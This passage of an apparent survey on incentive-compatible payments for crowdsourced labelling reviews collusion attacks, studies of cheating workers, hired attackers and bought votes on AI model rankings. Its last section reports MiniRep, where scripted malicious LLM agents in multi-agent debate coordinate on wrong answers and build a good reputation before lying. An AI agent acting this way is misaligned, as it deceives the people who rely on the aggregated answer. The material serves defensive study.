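All three mechanisms assume that every worker labels every photograph. In the bus job, that means 100,000 labels, twenty times as many as a requester would buy to get five opinions on each photograph. When the crowd is large, she can apply Mechanisms 2 and 3 to a random sample of workers and pay the others nothing. She must then pay the sampled workers more to keep the expected payment the same.

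The proofs also assume that rational workers apply the same rule to every photograph. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) drops this assumption for a related payment, *determinant mutual information* (DMI). Suppose two workers label four photographs, always see the same signals, and each signal is equally likely. DMI pays them a quarter of a point on average if they answer truthfully, but a full point every time if they both answer "bus, no bus, bus, no bus" without looking.

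The same trick defeats Mechanism 1. Workers who all alternate their answers have a mutual information of 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest work in the harder batch. Attackers could draw in other workers by announcing the pattern they will follow. A worker who copied it would earn 0.50 points from each attacker and nothing from truthful peers, so copying would pay better than answering truthfully once attackers exceeded 26 per cent of her peers. Showing the photographs to each worker in a different order would prevent workers from coordinating on position, but they could still coordinate on something visible, such as whether a picture is dark.

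Frongillo also shows that if the other workers do treat all photographs alike, a worker cannot gain under DMI by considering the whole batch before answering. For example, a peer reviewer who adjusts her marks to avoid rejecting every paper earns no more than one who reports her opinions.

A further assumption is that workers see only the labels they can report. For yes-or-no labels, mutual information is the absolute value of the Dasgupta–Ghosh score, so workers with finer impressions have the same incentive to change their threshold for reporting "satisfactory" that Frongillo and colleagues found under that score.

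### Exact payments from a few photographs

Errors that shrink as workers label more photographs are of little help to a requester whose workers label only 20 each. DMI, which Kong introduced in 2020, avoids sampling bias. For yes-or-no labels, it needs only four photographs, split into two blocks of two. A block scores 1 if both workers used both labels and their answers matched, −1 if both used both labels and their answers were opposite, and 0 otherwise. The payment is the product of the two block scores. A worker who clicks at random earns exactly zero on average.

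The drawback is that the payments are noisy. In the harder batch, a careful worker gains a point on about 5.6 per cent of such sets, loses one on about 2.4 per cent and receives nothing on the rest.

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that, for yes-or-no labels, no useful measure that obeys the data-processing inequality has an exact payment rule based on three photographs or fewer. With four or five photographs, DMI is the only such measure that has one, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six, other measures do too. If the requester can choose the number of photographs at random, an average of fewer than three is enough.

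*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) shows that, for larger sets of labels, a rule of this kind needs at least twice as many tasks as labels. With ten labels, each pair of workers must therefore label at least 20 photographs. These results concern incentives among rational workers, and none limits the effect of a coordinated attack.

### Workers who swap labels

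Mutual information does not depend on the names of the labels, so a worker who reports "no bus" for every bus and "bus" for everything else earns as much as a truthful one. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection to DMI. They consider the rule impractical for checking computations because a verifier who reverses every report is plainly malicious but still receives the highest possible pay. The objection applies equally to the three mechanisms here.

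Part of the problem is unavoidable. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a requester who knows nothing in advance about the signals cannot always pay workers more for telling the truth than for all swapping the labels in the same way. Suppose careful workers see a bus in 30 per cent of the photographs in collection A, and collection B is its mirror image, with the two labels exchanged. Truthful reports on A look exactly like swapped reports on B, so the requester must pay the same for both. The same holds for swapped reports on A and truthful reports on B. If truthful reports earned more than swapped ones on A, they would therefore earn less than swapped ones on B.

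The same limit applies to *Carrot and Stick* (2024), which designs payments for comparisons between items. Its payments are meant to make truthful reporting earn at least as much as any other equilibrium in which all workers use the same strategy, with a tie only when that strategy is relabelling.

But this impossibility does not explain why a worker who swaps *alone* should receive full pay. When the requester knows that workers' signals follow a common pattern, Kong and Schoenebeck's proof covers only swaps that everyone makes. This leaves room for the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule to penalise a lone swapper, who scores −0.18 in the harder batch under that rule and +0.18 under Mechanism 1. Mechanism 1 ignores the sign of each gap, which protects truthful workers from peers who reverse their labels but also protects those peers' pay.

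Swapping takes as much effort as honest work, so a rational worker has no reason to do it without a bribe. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, a bribe in the harder batch had to exceed 0.36 points for each reversed label. Under Mechanism 1, a worker who reverses a share x of her labels earns 0.18 × |1 − 2x|. Reversing a few labels still lowers her pay by 0.36 points each, but she loses nothing if she reverses them all. A briber who wants every label reversed can therefore persuade a rational worker with any payment above zero.

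Attackers who pool their signals earn even more than honest workers. Suppose ten of 100 workers in the harder batch pool their signals, know the right answer every time and always report the opposite. Their reports always match each other and are more closely related to the truth than any careful worker's reports. Under Mechanism 1, each attacker earns about 0.32 points per photograph, while a truthful worker earns about 0.19.

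Schoenebeck and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the payments to rational workers, and they leave detecting and punishing attackers to future work. Ten gold questions would usually expose a constant swapper, because in the harder batch a swapper gets about two right and a careful worker gets about eight. Withholding the swapper's pay would save money, and workers bribed to swap labels would again lose pay by doing so.

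Most other work addresses only one side of the problem. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) studies how to combine experts' reports when some experts are adversarial, and assumes that the others tell the truth. Liu and Wei addressed both sides in 2020, but for yes-or-no predictions.

Zhao and colleagues address both sides and make swapping unprofitable. With their payments for the harder batch, a lone swapper loses about four cents a photograph before counting the effort of looking. Unlike the mechanisms of Schoenebeck and colleagues, these payments require advance knowledge of the signals.

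## Evidence from real crowds

How well these methods work depends on who is in the crowd. Researchers have tried to measure the makeup of real crowds, mostly by paying people for small online tasks and counting how many broke the rules.

### Who fails the test questions

Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, paid 1,000 workers on the platform CrowdFlower 20 cents each to answer 34 questions about themselves and the tasks they had recently done. They left out some of the platform's usual quality controls to see how workers would behave without them, and they paid everyone, including those whose answers they later discarded.

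Of 1,000 workers, 432 failed at least one of two simple questions that tested whether they were reading. Of the 568 who passed both, only 335 answered the whole survey properly. Five experts then read the answers of the other 665 workers and sorted these workers by behaviour, placing some in two groups.

| Behaviour | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Fast deceivers | Typed gibberish, or pasted the survey's title into several boxes | Nearly 60% of those who failed a test question |
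| Rule breakers | Gave fewer than the five keywords requested | About 65% of the 233 who passed the tests but answered badly |
| Smart deceivers | Gave "one, two, three" as keywords, which satisfied the format | About 13% of the 665 |
| Inattentive workers | Gave valid answers but failed a test question | Over 6% |
| Ineligible workers | Said this was their first task, although the survey required five earlier ones | About 2.5% |

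Gadiraju and colleagues use "malicious" for workers with any ulterior motive, whether sabotage or quick money. All the behaviour in the table can be explained without sabotage. Entering gibberish was the fastest way to earn the flat fee of 20 cents, and the smart deceivers took just enough care to pass automatic checks. Both groups look rational in the sense used here. The closest available count of honest workers is the 335, about a third of the crowd, who did everything properly for the same fee, though some of them may have done so for fear of losing the payment.

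Kaufmann, Schulze and Veit (2011), in *More than fun and money*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk what motivated them. They paid 30 cents for a survey of 61 questions. About a third of the workers with usable responses failed at least one of three test questions, and excluding them left 431. Payment scored highest of 13 motives, averaging 3.0 on a scale from about −0.8 to 4. Freedom in how to do the task and the chance to use varied skills came next, at 2.4 each.

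These scores are weak evidence of how many workers are honest. The researchers had already excluded 218 people as spammers, who were probably the most interested in quick money. They also dropped payment from the rest of their analysis, because earlier research suggested that people do not answer candidly about how much money matters to them. Even workers who enjoy the work may click through the dull parts.

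### Why answers alone do not reveal sabotage

Gadiraju and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred malice from responses and could not learn workers' real intentions. More test questions would help only with the crudest attacks. They would quickly reveal that a worker was reversing every label, but not whether the worker was doing so on purpose or had misread the instructions.

A subtler attacker on the original bus job might lie about one photograph in 20, chosen at random, which lowers their accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent. To catch nine such attackers in ten while accusing only one careful worker in 20, the requester would need about 550 gold questions per worker. This estimate assumes that all careful workers are equally accurate. If some are right 86 per cent of the time because they have poor eyesight or a small screen, the requester cannot distinguish them from the attacker with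 any number of gold questions.

Completion time is another clue. Fast deceivers finished soonest, but smart deceivers took longer, and a saboteur has no reason to rush.

Many workers also changed their behaviour partway through. Among those who began with an acceptable answer and later gave a bad one, over 30 per cent first did so at the second open-ended question and about another 30 per cent at the fourth, where the survey began repeating its questions for a second task. The labelling model of Schoenebeck and colleagues assumes that each rational worker applies one rule to every photograph, but these workers did not behave that consistently. A requester who puts all her gold questions at the start would overestimate their reliability.

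### How many people cheat for a dollar

Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments*, used a website's server logs to see who had cheated, rather than relying on self-reports or answer quality. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to guess the site's purpose and audience from its name alone, and repeatedly told them not to visit it. The site displayed the answers, and the survey paid 30 cents, plus a dollar to anyone who got all five right.

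The analysis covered 2,124 people, divided at random into three groups. One group saw no special message. Another typed out a promise not to visit other websites. The third typed a summary of a warning that cheats could lose their payment, be unable to work for this requester again and have their names passed to other requesters.

| | No message | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in India who cheated | 41.6% | 18.3% |
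| Workers in the United States who cheated | 18.9% | 10.3% |

The promise made no statistically significant difference in either country. Among cheats in India, however, it cut the share who admitted cheating from 38 to about 11 per cent, so a requester who relied on confessions would have concluded that the promise worked.

The warning, which threatened a fine, cut cheating by roughly half, much as the theory of audits predicts. On these figures, at least 23 per cent of the Indian workers and 9 per cent of the Americans were rational, in that the threat changed their behaviour. More people abandoned the survey after the warning than after the promise (13.6 against 7.4 per cent), but the difference was too small to explain the fall in cheating.

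Everyone else is harder to classify. People who cheated despite the warning may have thought that nobody would catch them, and the study also counted as cheaters people who had misread the instructions. People who never cheated may be honest, or may have felt that a dollar was not worth the trouble. The dollar was worth far more in India, where the workers' average income was about a seventh of the American figure. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues cite a review of 63 studies of honesty, which found that a fairly consistent share of people always cheat, another share never do, and the rest respond to circumstances such as monitoring. That resembles a division into fixed types, but "always cheats" in these studies means cheating for gain, not wanting to spoil the result.

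The experiment also exposes a weakness of gold questions. Like a gold-question bonus, the dollar bonus rewarded correct answers, and it tempted people to look them up. Such a bonus encourages careful work only if careful work is the easiest way to get the answer.

### Hired attackers

If saboteurs are rare, someone who wants a wrong result can try to hire ordinary workers. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar tested this in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* by attacking their own task. They posted two tasks on Mechanical Turk under different names, each paying five cents. The target task asked people to type the word they saw in a picture. The attack task sent people to the target task with instructions about what to do there. In all, 1,140 workers took part.

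When the attack task gave no instructions about the answer, 74 per cent of workers completed it. In one version, the picture showed the handwritten word "fun", barely legible, and the instruction was to type "sun". The completion rate was similar, at 75 per cent, and "sun" was the most common answer, whereas people without instructions most often guessed "gun". In another version, the picture clearly showed "length" and the instruction was again to type "sun". Significantly fewer people completed this version, and 28 per cent of those who saw the picture typed "sun", while the rest gave the correct word.

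An attacker who recruits this way would fail on an easy picture, because the recruits would vote for the right answer by more than two to one. On an unclear picture the attack works, and most of the recruits may not realise they are doing harm, because they believe the hint. Payment rules that penalise lying have little effect on workers who think they are telling the truth.

Payment also affects how many people will knowingly take part. In a separate condition, a third of workers copied the details from a realistic photograph of a credit card and handed them over. *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015) again found that about a third of workers would pass on sensitive information, and that a higher payment doubled the share. Most models would count these workers as adversarial once they had accepted the job, but because they responded to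 payment throughout, they are closer to the bribed workers discussed earlier.

The attackers in these experiments were researchers, although the workers and the wrong answers were real. Fake reviews on Amazon are a case involving real customers. In *Behavioral Analysis of Review Fraud*, Kaghazgaran, Caverlee and Alfifi started from RapidWorkers, a crowdsourcing site where people are paid to write fake reviews, and traced the writers to their reviews on Amazon. The reviews often looked like legitimate opinions, but significant differences in behaviour exposed the writers.

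Public rankings of AI models face the same threat when they rely on visitors to vote for the better of two replies. Suppose visitors like two models equally, and a tenth of the votes come from people hired to support one of them. That model's share of the vote rises from 50 to 55 per cent, a gain of about 35 points on the Elo scale used in chess. If the ranking hides the models' names, the hired voters must first recognise their model from its style. Their votes can't be checked against a correct answer, and a bought vote looks like an honest preference. The hired voters are rational workers paid by an adversary. Statistical methods that treat each vote as a separate opinion will count the adversary's preference once for every vote bought.

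### Double or nothing

Most experiments on payments for labelling leave out attackers and test whether a better payment rule produces better labels. Paying more seems to do little for label quality. *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* reports that, in earlier research, higher pay generally made workers more willing to accept a task, or faster at it, without improving the quality of their work. Theory also predicts that a larger flat fee will not improve quality.

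Shah and Zhou (2014) changed the form of the payment in *Double or Nothing*. Workers may skip any question they are unsure about, and a few gold questions decide their pay. With three gold questions and a top payment of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct gold answer. Skipping a gold question leaves the reward unchanged, and a single wrong answer to one reduces it to zero.

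More generally, the requester chooses a confidence level T above which she wants workers to answer. A correct answer to a gold question multiplies the reward by 1/T, skipping the question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. If a worker thinks an answer is right with probability p, answering multiplies the expected reward by p/T, so answering is better than skipping only when p is greater than T.

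Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule that gives workers this incentive pays spammers as little, if the top payment is the same and pay cannot fall below zero. The reasoning is short when the questions have two options:

- Someone who guesses gets all three gold questions right one time in eight. Any rule must then pay the full 80 cents, because the record is perfect. Guessers therefore earn at least 10 cents on average, and double or nothing pays them exactly that, since it pays nothing after any mistake.
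- A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping. Since a wrong answer cannot cost more than the whole payment, a skip must be worth at least T times as much as a correct answer. Someone who skips all three gold questions therefore earns at least T³ times the top payment, which is again exactly what this rule pays.

An additive rule, which rewards each gold question separately, would pay a guesser 40 cents. The difference grows quickly with more gold questions. With ten, a guesser earns on average less than a tenth of a cent under double or nothing, but still 40 cents under the additive rule.

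Careful workers also lose some pay. Someone who is right nine times in ten earns an average of 58 cents with three gold questions, but 28 cents with ten, and with ten earns nothing about two times in three. The theory also assumes that workers already know how sure they are, so it leaves out the effort of looking. For yes-or-no photographs, T has to be above one half to give anyone a reason to skip. If T is 0.75 and there are three gold questions, a worker who skips the entire batch without opening a photograph earns 34 cents. A worker who looks at the photographs and is right nine times in ten averages only about 25 cents more, which may not be worth the effort for a long batch.

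The experiments on Mechanical Turk compared three payment arrangements across nine tasks, from labelling images to transcribing speech. One paid a fixed amount per correct answer, another used the skip option with double or nothing, and the third asked workers how confident they were and used a similar multiplying rule. Each arrangement had 35 workers per task, making 945 worker–task pairs. Workers made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted under the skip and confidence arrangements, and the total cost was similar or lower. Because skipping leaves fewer answers, Shah and Zhou also took majority votes among groups of three to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The skip arrangement gave fewer wrong labels in most cases, often half as many or fewer.

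It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the payments, because the new arrangements also changed the questions. An "I'm not sure" button might have removed many bad guesses even at a flat fee. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and say that moderate changes in the amounts would probably not have altered the results, because people who see a payment rule for only a few minutes do not work out the best strategy. They expect the incentives to matter more over the long run. The workers had completed at least 100 tasks with a 95 per cent approval rate, which probably excluded many spammers, and nobody took the role of an attacker. An attacker who gave deliberately wrong answers only to questions that were obviously not gold ones would lose no pay.

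### Peer prediction with real players

*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, describes the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, run in 2014 with over 3,000 people from Mechanical Turk. Players imagined that they were children collecting sweets on Halloween. Each secretly received one of two kinds of sweet from the same house, and a clown then asked which kind they had. The clown paid each player according to their own claim and the other players' claims. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of past claims. Each player received $1 for taking part and a bonus of between $0.10 and $1.50.

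The researchers tried several payment rules of the kind that Jurca and Faltings designed. Some paid more when everyone made the same claim than when everyone told the truth. In one example, players earned $1.20 or $1.50 for identical claims, depending on the sweet, and an average of $0.91 for telling the truth. Under such rules, most players settled on identical claims. Other rules made identical claims unprofitable or unstable, as in the scheme that pays only when exactly one report disagrees. Players then stopped making identical claims but did not start telling the truth.

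Another 411 people played alone, without peer prediction, and most of them told the truth consistently. This fits poorly with the division into fixed types, because these people behaved like honest workers and there is no reason to think that the players in the other groups were a different sort of person. Payment for matching seems to have led people to treat the question as a game instead of just answering it. A requester who introduces such payments may cause some of her honest workers to stop answering honestly.

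The result does not transfer directly to labelling. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that reporting a sweet took almost no effort, and that nobody told the players that truth-telling was an equilibrium. A real requester would tell workers this. In the bus job, the flat fee that kept the solitary players truthful would also pay workers who did not look. The players could also learn from each other's past claims, which labellers usually cannot do. The experiment paid for agreement on a single item, so it did not test the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule or the payments based on mutual information.

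Results from related rules are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a rule called the Bayesian truth serum rewarded candid answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a randomised trial of *reciprocal scoring* by Karger and colleagues, in which 1,284 people from Prolific each made ten forecasts. Some were told they would earn most by predicting what a group of proven forecasters had said. Their forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of participants with no incentive to be accurate. However, the proven forecasters were a separate team whose pay depended on the truth, so the participants were in effect matching a trusted rater. The trial did not show what happens when ordinary workers are paid for matching each other.

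Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such rules and found the evidence that they work limited and generally weak. He does not yet recommend them for use in science, policy or business. He considers complexity the main obstacle, because a payment cannot motivate people who do not understand how their answers affect it. Shah and Zhou needed four sentences to explain double or nothing to workers. The mechanism that recovers hidden labels from triples of workers would need a much longer explanation, and a requester might have to simply tell workers that honest work pays best and hope they believe it.

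### Many accounts, one source

In 2018, researchers who used Mechanical Turk began to suspect that bots were filling in their surveys. In *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, Moss describes video interviews with the people behind bad responses, and a global trade that includes click farms, rented accounts and courses in survey fraud. He estimates that about 40 per cent of online survey responses are unusable. Moss works for CloudResearch, which sells access to survey participants and so has a commercial interest in the problem. If the figure held in a labelling crowd, it would be at the limit allowed by Jain and Orlitsky's proof.

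Someone who runs 50 accounts for money is a rational worker, and a payment rule that rewarded careful answers might improve their work. But each account supplies its own batch of labels, and robust learning counts batches, so one person's decision to stop reading corrupts 50 batches on the same day. Bad responses distort estimates of rare things the most. Moss mentions widely shared findings about people drinking bleach. If nobody in a survey had drunk bleach but a tenth of respondents clicked at random, 5 per cent would appear to have drunk it.

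Attention checks work because people who aren't reading get them wrong. A program built on a language model processes every question, so it can pass the kind of check that 432 workers failed in Gadiraju and colleagues' study. This may do no harm on questions with a correct answer if the model is accurate, but on matters of opinion the requester gets the model's answers and believes they are her workers' views.

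Workers who paste questions into a language model are usually rational, since this saves them effort, and some may honestly think the model does the job better. Even careful workers make the same mistakes as each other if they use the same model, which violates the Dawid–Skene assumption of independent errors.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 workers on the bus job use the same model, which is right nine times in ten, and the other 40 look at the photographs themselves and are just as accurate. If all 100 had looked, the majority would almost never have been wrong. With 60 using the model, each label is as reliable as before, but the majority is wrong whenever the model is, on one photograph in ten. About 45 model users are enough to make the majority wrong on a typical photograph that the model gets wrong, and it would take the same number of attackers.

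Agreement payments make this worse. When half of the photographs show a bus, two careful workers earn 0.32 points from each other under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. Two users of the same model always agree, so they earn 0.50. In this crowd, a model user averages about 0.43 points a photograph and a worker who looks at the photographs averages 0.32, before counting the effort of looking. Payments based on mutual information give the same figures. Rational workers would therefore all switch to the model, and the requester would pay 100 people for the same model's answers, which she could have bought once. In 2025, Zhang, Pang and colleagues proposed a correction for model answers that addresses this problem, provided that the requester can guess which models her workers use.

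### Crowds of AI agents

Some crowds consist entirely of AI agents. In *multi-agent debate*, several agents built on language models answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own and combine the revised answers into one. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what happens when some agents are malicious and the system weights answers by reputation.

They give an example in which seven of ten agents solve a geometry problem correctly, while three malicious agents with good records all submit the same wrong answer. The wrong answer wins if each malicious agent has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest one. Under the exponential rule described earlier, with a base of 0.5, each malicious agent would have enough weight with two fewer failed audits than an honest agent.

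MiniRep therefore judges agents on their current answer as well as their history. It scores each answer by its support from other agents and a small language model's assessment of its content, and a separate detector checks for signs of manipulation. An agent with an excellent record can lose most of its influence at once if its latest answer looks wrong. The system also limits the total weight of all agents built on the same model so that ten copies do not count as ten independent opinions, a protection that a labelling requester lacks when her workers share a model.

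Zhang and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack. In some, the malicious agents agreed on a wrong answer. In others, they built up a reputation before they started to lie, a tactic the older master–worker simulations left out. On a set of mathematics problems, MiniRep was right 62 per cent of the time under attack, compared with 54 per cent for the best other method, and it beat all the other methods in 84 of 112 combinations of attack and crowd. Without an attack, it was right 67 per cent of the time, but results on the other tasks were more mixed.

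The researchers simulated the malicious agents by scripting their attacks, and nobody paid any of the agents, so the experiment has no rational type. The limit on copies also depends on an accurate register of which model each agent runs. An owner who wants more influence or income has a reason to enter ten copies of a model under ten names.
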